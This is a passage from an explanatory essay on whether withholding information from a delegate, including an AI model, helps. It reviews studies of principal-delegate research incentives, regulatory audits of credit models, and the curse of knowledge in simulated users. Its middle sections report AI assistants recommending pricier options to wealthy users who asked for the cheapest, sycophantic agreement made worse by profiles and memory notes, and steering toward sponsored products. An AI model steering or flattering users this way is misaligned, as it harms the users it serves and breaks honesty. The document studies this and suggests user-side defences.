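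A principal and a delegate face a choice between a new project and the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The project is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project is worth 40 to the principal and 60 to the delegate, while a bad one is worth -60 to the principal and -40 to the delegate. If they learn which it is, they agree on whether to take it. Otherwise, the principal wants the project only if it has at least a 60% chance of being good, while the delegate needs only a 40% chance.

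The principal and the delegate can both do research, and more effort gives a better chance of finding the answer. The effort needed for a chance of e reduces the principal's payoff by 15e². If the principal keeps authority and researches alone, it does best by choosing a two-thirds chance of finding the answer, for a net payoff of 6.7.

Now suppose the principal hands the decision to a weak delegate, for which the same chance costs 30e². Hidir and Migrow's formulas give an equilibrium in which the principal finds the answer half the time. The principal recommends the project if it learns that the project is good, and otherwise recommends the status quo. When the principal recommends the status quo, a delegate that has found nothing lowers its estimate of the chance that the project is good from 50% to about 33%. This is below its 40% threshold, so it follows the advice.

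The delegate also does some research, because it might find a good project the principal missed. It overrules the principal only when it has found the answer, in which case the principal would agree. The principal's payoff rises to 8.8.

A somewhat better delegate can be worse for the principal:

| Delegate's research cost | Chance it finds the answer | Does it follow advice? | Principal's payoff |
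|---|---|---|---|
| 30e² (weak) | 25% | Yes | 8.8 |
| 17.5e² (middling) | 57% | No | 7.1 |
| 12.5e² (strong) | 80% | No | 14.0 |

If the middling delegate followed advice, the principal would leave more of the work to it and find the answer only 22% of the time. The project would then still have a 44% chance of being good when the principal recommended the status quo, so the delegate would go ahead with it. Because the delegate won't follow advice, the principal does no research, and the delegate takes the project whenever it finds nothing. The strong delegate also ignores advice, but it finds the answer so often that the principal does best with it.

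The weak delegate's advantage depends on the principal being good at research. If research took the principal twice as much effort, no delegate, however weak, would follow the principal's advice. People often give a task to an AI because it can find things out more easily than they can, and this argument for a weak delegate doesn't apply in those cases. The argument also doesn't show that withholding a file from a strong delegate would help, because the delegate could still easily do research elsewhere and so might be no more willing to follow advice.

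### Are simpler models easier to oversee?

A principal might also limit a delegate to make its work easier to check. A bank's credit model with hundreds of inputs is harder to inspect than a formula with five. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two ways for a regulator to oversee a lender whose goals differ from the regulator's. The regulator can require a model simple enough to understand completely, or it can allow a complex model and audit a simple summary of it.

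In their version of an audit, the regulator picks a few variables, such as past defaults or credit limits, and fits a simple formula that predicts the lender's scores from those variables. It then requires the weights in this formula to match its own targets. The lender can choose the rest of the model freely.

A simple model gives the regulator full control but can't use most of the data, while an audited complex model uses all the data but leaves some disagreement between the regulator and the delegate. Blattner and colleagues prove that the audit is better whenever a few variables can capture this disagreement more accurately than a simple model can capture the regulator's ideal. For example, suppose the best simple model has an average squared error of 0.02 relative to that ideal. The audited model is better if the disagreement missed by the audit produces an error of 0.005, but worse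 if the disagreement is spread over hundreds of variables and the audit misses enough to produce an error of 0.03.

Making a model simpler can even create a conflict between the people who build it and the people who use it. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts the risk of a disease, which is 10% for one kind of patient and 30% for another. The vendor's patients are evenly split between the two kinds, but 90% of the hospital's are of the second kind. A flexible tool would report 10% and 30%, which would satisfy both sides. If the tool had to give every patient the same number, the vendor would want 20% and the hospital 28%. Blattner and colleagues find that a fully flexible model needs no audit when the two sides disagree only about which people matter most.

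They tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables to predict who would repay, and the simple one used five. The simple model was less informed, but it was also less capable, because it could only add up its inputs with fixed weights. The regulator in the test wanted accurate predictions and a smaller gap between minority applicants and others. Each audit could use five variables. One kind of audit used the variables that best summarized the model overall, while a targeted audit used those that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority, since that was where the two sides disagreed.

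| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.6 | 0.093 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.103 |

Both audited models had smaller gaps and smaller errors than either simple model. The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap, with about the same error as the general audit. Simplifying the model also reduced the gap, so it has some value when the alternative is no oversight, but it reduced accuracy more than an audit did.

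In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model predicted repayment in a recession. Blattner and colleagues simulated this by assuming that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times. The prediction error was 0.178 for the complex model with no limits and 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple model. It was 0.156 with either kind of audit, so which variables the regulator checked mattered little in this test.

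Neither test shows that complex models are always easier to control. The regulator knew what the lender wanted and had the data to work out where the lender's preferred model differed from its own. The lender also had to pass the audit before using the model. Waiting for defaults would give the regulator more evidence, but it would come late, and the regulator could blame the model for defaults caused by a bad year. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) separates the stage a rule applies to from the stage at which the regulator checks compliance. Either can come before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment.

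A principal who doesn't know how an AI's goals differ from its own can't target an audit this way. It could instead use a general audit or hidden tests, or restrict the AI to a model simple enough to read in full. Restricting the AI loses the most accuracy when the task depends on many small clues, and the least when a short formula can achieve most of the possible accuracy.

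## Does withholding personal details stop an assistant from steering its user?

Users can rarely choose how simple an AI model is, but they can often choose which personal details it sees. Withholding those details might prevent *steering*, in which an assistant uses what it knows about a user to move their choices away from what they asked for. It might recommend more expensive products to a rich user, tailor an argument to someone's background, or flatter a user by agreeing with their mistaken belief. Hiding a user's finances can remove much of the extra spending, but hiding demographic details barely weakens an AI's arguments. The evidence on flattery is more mixed.

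### Richer users get dearer recommendations

The $601 ticket that an assistant recommended to a traveller who wanted the most affordable fare comes from an experiment in which Priyanshu and colleagues ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models. In each trial, a model searched a fixed catalogue of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 computer science PhD programmes, and recommended five. The flights, from Denver to Chicago, cost between $91 and $883.

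The 32 invented users were all called Alex and differed in five attributes: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two levels, such as a high net worth or money troubles, and each combination appeared once. Every wealthy user therefore had a counterpart with money troubles who matched on the other four attributes. Both made identical requests, so any consistent difference in the recommendations they received had to come from the personal data.

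The table shows how much more the recommendations cost, on average, for the 16 rich users than for the 16 poor ones when the model could look up all five attributes. The figures average over requests for any option, the cheapest, the best, and one within a set limit.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
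| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

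The dashes mark results the researchers left out because the model invented catalogue entries too often. For eight of the 13 models, the gap was statistically reliable in every domain with usable data.

More capable models were no safer, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall. Qwen3.5-2B and GPT-5-nano had the smallest flight gaps. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, which suggests that its gap was small because it was a weak assistant. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials but barely used them, so looking up a user's finances does not always lead a model to recommend more expensive flights to rich users.

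Most of the gap came from higher prices for the rich. Compared with a model given no information about the user, personal data raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones. For insurance, it raised the monthly price by $172 for rich users and lowered it by only $14 for poor ones.

### When a dearer recommendation is steering

A richer user may want the more expensive option. Someone who asks for a flight to Chicago might happily pay more for a better seat, and an assistant that recommends one for that reason is doing its job. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't measure whether the recommendations left users better or worse off, so most of these gaps don't show that the assistant acted against anyone's interests.

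A request for the cheapest flight removes that ambiguity. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones, a gap of $208, compared with $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. So although Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest flight gap across all requests, it mostly did what users asked when they were explicit about price. Models that recommended more expensive flights for this request rarely mentioned weighing anything against cost.

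When users asked for a flight under $200 instead of the "cheapest" one, the gap fell to nearly zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to its estimate of what the user can afford. A dollar limit leaves less room for interpretation and also limits overpayment. The cheapest flight cost $91, so an assistant that respects a $200 limit can't make a user overpay by more than $109.

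### Which details made the difference

The researchers compared 14 levels of access. At one extreme the model had no personal data, and at the other it had the user's full profile in its prompt. In between, some models could look up the profile but not one particular attribute. Others had no profile but could open some or all of the user's ten emails, two of which related to each attribute. These are the flight gaps for four of the models:

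| What the model could see | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile in the prompt | $153 | $134 | $136 | $249 |
| Full profile, if it looked | $107 | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| All but finances | −$11 | −$1 | $4 | $17 |
| All but job | $117 | $123 | $224 | $197 |
| All but health | $92 | $88 | $176 | $155 |
| All but life events | $113 | $96 | $214 | $178 |
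| All but neighbourhood | $119 | $99 | $214 | $178 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $41 | $59 | $91 |
| Any two emails | $68 | $149 | $248 | $175 |
| Email subject lines only | $1 | $0 | −$2 | −$1 |

Hiding finances nearly closed the gap for every model. Across all 13, it ended up between −$11 and $17.

However, the design of the experiment made this result almost inevitable. Each combination of job, health, life events and neighbourhood appeared once with wealth and once without, so a model without the financial data had no way to distinguish rich users from poor ones. In real life, executives in expensive neighbourhoods are usually rich, so an assistant that has a user's job and address might still recommend pricier flights after the user hides their bank balance. The result shows that financial data caused the gap between the users in the experiment, but not that hiding this data alone would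 protect a real user.

Hiding other attributes did little and sometimes backfired. Hiding the job widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models and raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models put more weight on the remaining financial information. For example, if Alex is rich but works hourly shifts, a model has conflicting evidence about what to recommend, and hiding the job leaves only the evidence of wealth.

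Limiting how many emails an assistant can open could be worse than sharing the whole inbox. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $59 when it could open all ten emails and $248 when it could open only two. The limit still let models choose which two to read, and Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials. With more emails, other details may have diluted the evidence of wealth. A user who wants to restrict an assistant's access should therefore choose which emails it can read, not just how many.

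### Working out what the user left out

Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that assistants can reconstruct a user's wealth from indirect signals, but the emails in their study weren't very subtle. A rich user's tax email mentioned $847,000 in capital gains, while a poor user's mentioned an income of $31,400. When models could see only the subject lines, which were the same for both groups, none showed a reliable gap between the groups. The study is good evidence that models will look for financial facts that aren't in a profile, but weaker evidence that they can deduce wealth from faint clues.

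Real conversations provide a better test. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student sent an average of 90 queries, on topics such as coursework, writing, health and travel. Two models then tried to describe each student's political views from their chats. GPT 4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

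The models also used what they had inferred. When a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations of policy issues as closer to their own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. When it couldn't infer their politics, the ratings didn't shift this way. Leaving politics out of a profile therefore protects a user very little if the assistant can still read their old chats.

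### Personal data adds little to an AI's arguments

An assistant could also use personal data to argue more persuasively. The best-known evidence is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated political and social issues in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to persuade.

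Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Their odds of ending up closer to the opponent's side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with their personal details than against a human without them. In other words, when the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Giving human debaters the same details had no clear effect.

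But that comparison changes both the debater and the information, so measuring the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error. The informed GPT-4 had 49% higher odds of persuading people than the uninformed one, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 128%. This means the informed GPT-4 would be the more persuasive of the two about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. The experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personal data or with none.

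A much larger study narrows this down. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, each of which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and their reasons for it, in the model's prompt.
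- They trained models on earlier conversations together with each participant's views and nine facts about their demographics and politics.
- They trained a second model on the same data to pick whichever of several draft replies was likely to persuade that participant most.

Without personalisation, a conversation moved people by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points, or about 5% of that effect, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to provide lots of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

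These studies conflict less than they appear to. The GPT-4 debates had only 150 participants in each of the two relevant groups, so they couldn't have detected an effect as small as 5%. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence. In the larger study, people exchanged an average of seven turns with a model, which could provide many more facts. The model could also learn about participants from their replies, so hiding a profile from it doesn't leave it completely uninformed.

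How a model uses personal data also matters, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that this may explain the conflicting findings. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones, even when it was given more attributes. This may be because the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone, or because GPT-4 was wrong about what particular groups believe. Bad tailoring can be worse than none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals that matched the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse.

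Withholding demographic details from an AI that is trying to change someone's politics would therefore remove only a small part of its influence. Financial data matters much more when people shop because it can also affect which products the assistant recommends, as it did in the shopping experiment. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers had already chosen which position the AI would argue for, so personal data could only help it choose its arguments.

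### Does knowing the user make a model agree too much?

Models sometimes flatter users or agree with them when they shouldn't, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Personal details could make this worse by showing the model what the user wants to hear.

Jain and colleagues tested this with their students' chats. They gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers presented each dilemma alone, with a student's chats, with a short profile that a model had extracted from those chats, or with unrelated conversations of similar length.

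| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with the extracted profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

Three of the models were much more sycophantic when given the profile than when given the chats it came from, even though the profile contains less information about the user. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because the researchers told the models to personalise their answers when they provided a profile. Personal information also doesn't account for the whole effect, since unrelated conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy rate by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.

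A summary can also do harm by leaving out the wrong things. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems, which save short notes from a user's conversations and add them to later prompts. In simulated conversations, a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. The researchers then asked a related question and measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the one the user's mistake implied.

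When GPT-5.2 could see the full conversation, it did this on 5.7% of the moral questions. When it had notes from the memory systems instead, the rate rose to 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the system. On science and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues attribute the increase to how the systems take notes, since they tend to keep the user's claim and drop the context that corrects it. With Mem0, the system with the 41.2% rate, the rate was about the same whether or not the assistant had originally pushed back, but it fell from about 42% to 7% if the user had admitted the mistake.

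Sycophancy can be reduced without deleting these notes. Bensal and colleagues did so by including the assistant's side of the conversation, and by storing a summary of the whole exchange, without making the system worse at recalling facts. Notes can also help. On moral questions where the user had been right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, notes led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time.

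The effect of personal details also depends on where they appear and whether they are relevant to the message. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. Putting that user's profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. The right profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

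### Advisers that keep their independence

Personal context doesn't always make a model give in to its user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) separated the tone of a model's responses from their substance. They tested nine models with and without a randomly chosen user profile, and had another model compare the two responses. If the profile made no difference, the personalised response would win 50% of the comparisons.

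| Task | More emotional support | More hedging | More accommodating on substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debate, after the user disagrees | – | – | 73% |

In the advice task, the personalised response was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time (last column), and was usually less accepting. The models used the profile to suggest another way of seeing the situation, often by pointing to the user's own traits. In moral judgments, a profile made the response gentler but didn't change how much the model blamed the user. In debates, a profile made models more open to the user's side.

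Kelley and Riedl also had two copies of one model debate for ten rounds, with one copy playing the user. Knowing the user's profile didn't make the other copy significantly more likely to switch sides, but it did switch more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experience. Hiding a stored profile wouldn't prevent that, because the user would still supply the details.

Kelley and Riedl's moral judgment result seems to contradict that of Jain and colleagues, who took their dilemmas from the same forum. The profiles may explain the difference. Kelley and Riedl paired dilemmas with random profiles and gave no instructions for using them, whereas Jain and colleagues used real students' profiles and asked for personalised answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a mismatched profile has little effect fits this explanation. The two studies also used different models and measures.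 Both relied on an AI judge, and users might take a warm, hedged reply as agreement even when the judge didn't.

### What to withhold, and when to give an instruction instead

Financial details are the best ones to withhold when an assistant is shopping and the user's wealth shouldn't affect the choice. That includes tax emails and investment statements as well as the income field, since an assistant with access to the inbox may find them. The traveller flying to Chicago could paste the new meeting time into the request without giving the assistant access to the rest of the inbox. But someone short of money may want the assistant to know, because assistants with personal data recommended lower-priced options to poor users.

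A user who wants an independent opinion is better off leaving out their own view and any stored notes about it. If the earlier conversation is relevant, it's safer to include all of it than to include only a few notes on the user's beliefs. For personal advice, there is less reason to hide background details, because they can help a model challenge the user. Hiding age, gender or education to avoid political persuasion isn't worth much effort.

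A clear instruction works better when the user can say exactly what they want. "Under $200" is easy to follow and check, and it lets the assistant use the calendar, the inbox and anything else that helps. "The cheapest" was enough for some models but not for others. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test a direct instruction to ignore the user's wealth, so it's unclear how well that would work. Someone who wants the best insurance plan for a complicated illness has no simple number to give, and a strict price limit could rule out the right plan.

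The user's instructions are also a better defence than withholding details when the steering doesn't depend on personal data. The company that runs an assistant may tell it to favour sponsored products, and it can do so without knowing anything about the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier study in which the company gently nudged 23 models, and most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper tested four short user prompts, and the most effective one made such recommendations 47 times rarer across ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models.

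Inviting disagreement may reduce flattery. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to other views and 14% when the user seemed open to them. That difference is nearly three times the average effect of adding a profile, although the messages may have differed in other ways.

When users can't tell whether personal details are helping, they can make the same request with and without them and compare the answers. Jain and colleagues suggest that systems could use a similar comparison to detect their own sycophancy.

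## Does knowing less help a delegate predict what other people think?

Withholding information from a delegate can also help when it isn't trying to steer anyone. Some tasks require predicting how less-informed people will respond, such as judging whether a beginner will understand a manual or estimating what customers will pay for a product. To do this well, the delegate has to set aside what it knows that they don't. The *curse of knowledge* is the tendency to fail at this and so overestimate how much other people know.

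Suppose an AI has to price a used camera for its owner. Buyers see only the photos and think the camera is worth $50. The AI has seen both the photos and the repair records, and knows the camera is worth $80. If the AI reasoned perfectly, the records wouldn't make it worse at predicting what buyers think, because it could work out what the photos alone suggest and predict $50.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber describe the usual error as a weighted average. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, give this formula, where w is the strength of the curse:

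prediction = w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (other person's estimate).

If w is 0.4, the AI predicts 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62. An owner who asks for $62 won't find a buyer. If the records had shown the camera was worth only $20, the AI would have predicted $38, and the owner would have sold it for $12 less than buyers were willing to pay. Buyers would gain from that mistake. Camerer and colleagues also note that the curse can make markets with hidden defects work better.

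An AI that sees only the photos can't make this error. If it knows the market for used cameras, it might guess between $45 and $55, all closer than $62. But if it knows nothing about cameras, it might guess $20. Knowing less helps only if it leaves the delegate with the same information as the buyers.

An owner who knew w could also correct the informed AI's prediction by computing (62 − 0.4 × 80)/0.6 = 50, but an owner would rarely know w.

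### Predicting people who don't know the answer

To measure the curse of knowledge, Camerer and colleagues asked 51 students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written at the start of that year. Two months later, other students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added. They had to predict the first group's average guess, so they should have ignored those figures.

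Some of them made these predictions alone. Others traded assets that paid out the first group's average guess, so good estimates were profitable. The individual predictions and the market prices both leaned towards the actual earnings. *Information Projection* (Madarász 2012) puts the bias at about 60% for individual judgments and 30% for market prices, which correspond to weights of 0.6 and 0.3. Trading seems to have helped because the less biased traders were slightly more active. Telling people the right answer after each guess had no clear effect.

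The most direct evidence that knowing less helps comes from another 31 students, who did not see the 1980 earnings. Their predictions of the first group's average showed no bias.

One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the curse might work. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had lowered the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. Someone who knows the 1980 figure can see that this detail explains the rise, and may assume that any reader would have added back the 30 cents. But readers who didn't know the 1980 figure had less reason to notice the detail.

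People who choose a delegate often don't anticipate the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), participants predicted how long someone would take to solve a puzzle. Solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting those who ran out of time as 600. Predictors who knew the solution guessed 216 seconds, and those who didn't guessed 281. The informed predictors also earned less, $1.46 against $1.77, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Another 53 people had to tie their pay to either an informed or an uninformed predictor, and 33 chose an informed one.

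In a second experiment, participants guessed what percentage of people would spot the difference between two nearly identical pictures. The true figure was 20%. Participants guessed 58% on average when they were given the answer and 30% when they weren't. But 13 of the 66 participants who weren't given the answer found it themselves, and they guessed 63% on average, while the other 53 guessed 22%. Hiding the answer therefore helps only if the delegate can't find it alone, and a capable AI often can.

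Knowing the answer can also improve a prediction. Loewenstein and colleagues point to trivia questions, where a surprising answer suggests that few people will get it right. They also describe a 1999 study by Hinds, in which experts at using a telephone headset were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would need to learn the basics. This result favors moderate knowledge over expertise, but it isn't evidence for ignorance. Experts may also differ from other people in skill, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of information.

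### Overestimating how many people know

Madarász models the same bias in a different way. In his theory of *information projection*, people exaggerate the probability that others have their information. If the true probability is p, a biased person believes it is

(1 − ρ)p + ρ,

where ρ runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (certainty that everyone knows).

Madarász cites an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a song for a listener. The tappers expected listeners to identify about 50% of the songs, but listeners identified only 2.5%. A ρ of about 0.49 would produce that gap, since 0.51 × 0.025 + 0.49 is about 0.5. In later studies, bystanders made the same mistake only when they knew the song.

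The two formulas can give different predictions. Suppose the AI learns one good fact and one bad fact from the camera's repair records, and they cancel out, so the AI also values the camera at $50. The weighted average then predicts no error, but in Madarász's model the AI would still overestimate how many buyers know about the repairs.

His model also explains why experts use too much jargon. Suppose a reader has to choose between two settings on a device. A plain description leads 60% of readers to the right one. A technical term identifies it exactly, but no reader knows the jargon, so they guess and are right 50% of the time. A writer with a ρ of 0.4 thinks that 40% of readers know the jargon, and so expects the term to work 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. The writer expects the plain description to work 66% of the time, and so chooses the term. Madarász concludes that people with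 less expertise are the best judges of whether a textbook suits its readers, but he derives this from the model and doesn't test it.

### How strong is the curse in adults?

Psychologists disagree about the size of the effect in a different kind of task. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) used a story in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance, on average, that she would look there first, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the violin had been moved.

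*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven versions of this study, with 3,074 people in total. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. In their largest experiment, the two averages were 22% and 17%. They also doubt that the task measures the curse properly. In one experiment, people who knew that the violin was in a *purple* container also gave the red one a higher chance than uninformed people did.

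This is good evidence that the curse is weak in stories like Vicki's, but the result may not apply to other tasks. In the picture experiment, the gap between 58% and 30% is almost a standard deviation. Participants learn exactly what Vicki saw from her story, but someone who knows the difference between two pictures has to imagine not noticing it. Testing a manual is probably more like the picture task.

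### Can a language model ignore what it knows?

Companies and researchers now use language models to play customers, survey respondents and pupils. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of getting a capable model to act like a learner.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can play a character who doesn't know something the model knows. In one scene, a character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model playing the character sees the sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks. A companion then asks what the mechanics said. Zhang ran each scene twice with different hidden facts to measure how often a model would mention the right one by chance.

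Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than chance would explain, and speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Most of the models answered correctly when Zhang asked what the character could hear and understand, but they didn't apply those limits to the character's behavior.

Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely leaked the hidden facts. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose leak rate for speech in an unknown language fell from 26 points to 3 with more reasoning effort. But a model that rarely leaked with one prompt format could leak more with another. Changing the prompt's layout and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate for unheard speech from 0 to 21 points.

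Zhang also compared instructions with removal:

- Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand reduced the leak by about 20 points, from 82 points for unknown languages and 87 for unheard speech. It also made characters 9 points less likely to use facts they were allowed to know.
- In a separate set of scenes, Zhang replaced each hidden fact with whatever the character could still observe, such as someone putting something away. The leak fell from 61 points to zero, and characters used permitted facts as often as before.

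A model obviously can't leak a fact it never received, so the more useful finding is how much of the leak remained after a direct instruction. What replaces the fact also matters. When Zhang deleted the whole event, characters who could have seen part of it mentioned that part only 32% of the time, compared with 100% when the input still described it.

### Knowledge from training

A principal can delete a fact from the prompt, but can't delete one that the model learned in training. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used simulated survey respondents to test whether models can ignore such facts. They paired obscure real products and organisations with similarly named invented ones, such as "psyllium husk" and "Psyllyer humb", and told five models to answer as someone who had never heard of the item.

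In a check of two models, the simulated respondents never claimed to know a real item. Yet across all five models, they rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher than invented ones on a 1-to-7 scale, and household chemicals with bad reputations 0.57 points lower. Asking a simulated customer whether it knows a product is therefore a poor test of whether that knowledge affects its answers. But Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, and people who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer its name to the invented one.

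Simulated pupils have a similar problem. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils in which the pupil departed at least once from its assigned knowledge. In a lesson on subtraction, 67% of these departures involved knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had, compared with 37% and 55% in two other lessons.

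The researchers then replayed some of the moments when a simulated pupil had known too much. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat made the same kind of mistake 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 90% of the time when its instructions included the earlier conversation. The replays used only cases where a model had already failed once, so these rates don't measure how often simulated pupils fail in general. More capable models usually did better, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

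Simulated novices also recover from errors too easily. In *BEAGLE* (2026), ordinary models playing novices repeated a type of error in only 7.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% for a simulator designed to restrict what the novice could do. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models' reasoning was too coherent and too wordy compared with that of real learners. Giving the models more context made both problems worse.

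Some researchers try to model a learner's ignorance instead of asking an AI model to act ignorant. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes a system that estimates what a student knows at each step and uses fixed rules to limit the simulated student's behaviour accordingly. On three sets of real students' answers, the spread of its simulated scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real spread than the best competing method's was. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models on artificial examples of faulty reasoning, and the models became better at predicting the wrong answer a given misconception would produce. These methods need more information about the learner, including which mistakes learners tend to make.

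None of these AI studies isolates the effect of ignorance on predictions about real people. A direct test would give one copy of a model the answer to a puzzle, withhold it from another copy, and compare both copies' predictions with how real people did on the puzzle. Zhang's experiment comes closest because it changes only what the model sees. But its characters are fictional, so it measures leaks rather than accuracy.

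### Testing a manual on an AI

A company testing a manual can still remove some of the AI's unwanted knowledge. It can start a new session and give the AI only the manual and whatever else a customer would have, leaving out design documents and earlier discussions of the product. It can then ask the AI to follow the instructions rather than predict what a beginner would do.

If the AI gets stuck because the manual is missing a step, customers probably will too. If it succeeds, a beginner might still fail, because the AI may know the technical terms from its training. A weaker model wouldn't necessarily solve this, since its mistakes may not be the ones beginners make. The company would still need to try the manual on a few real beginners.

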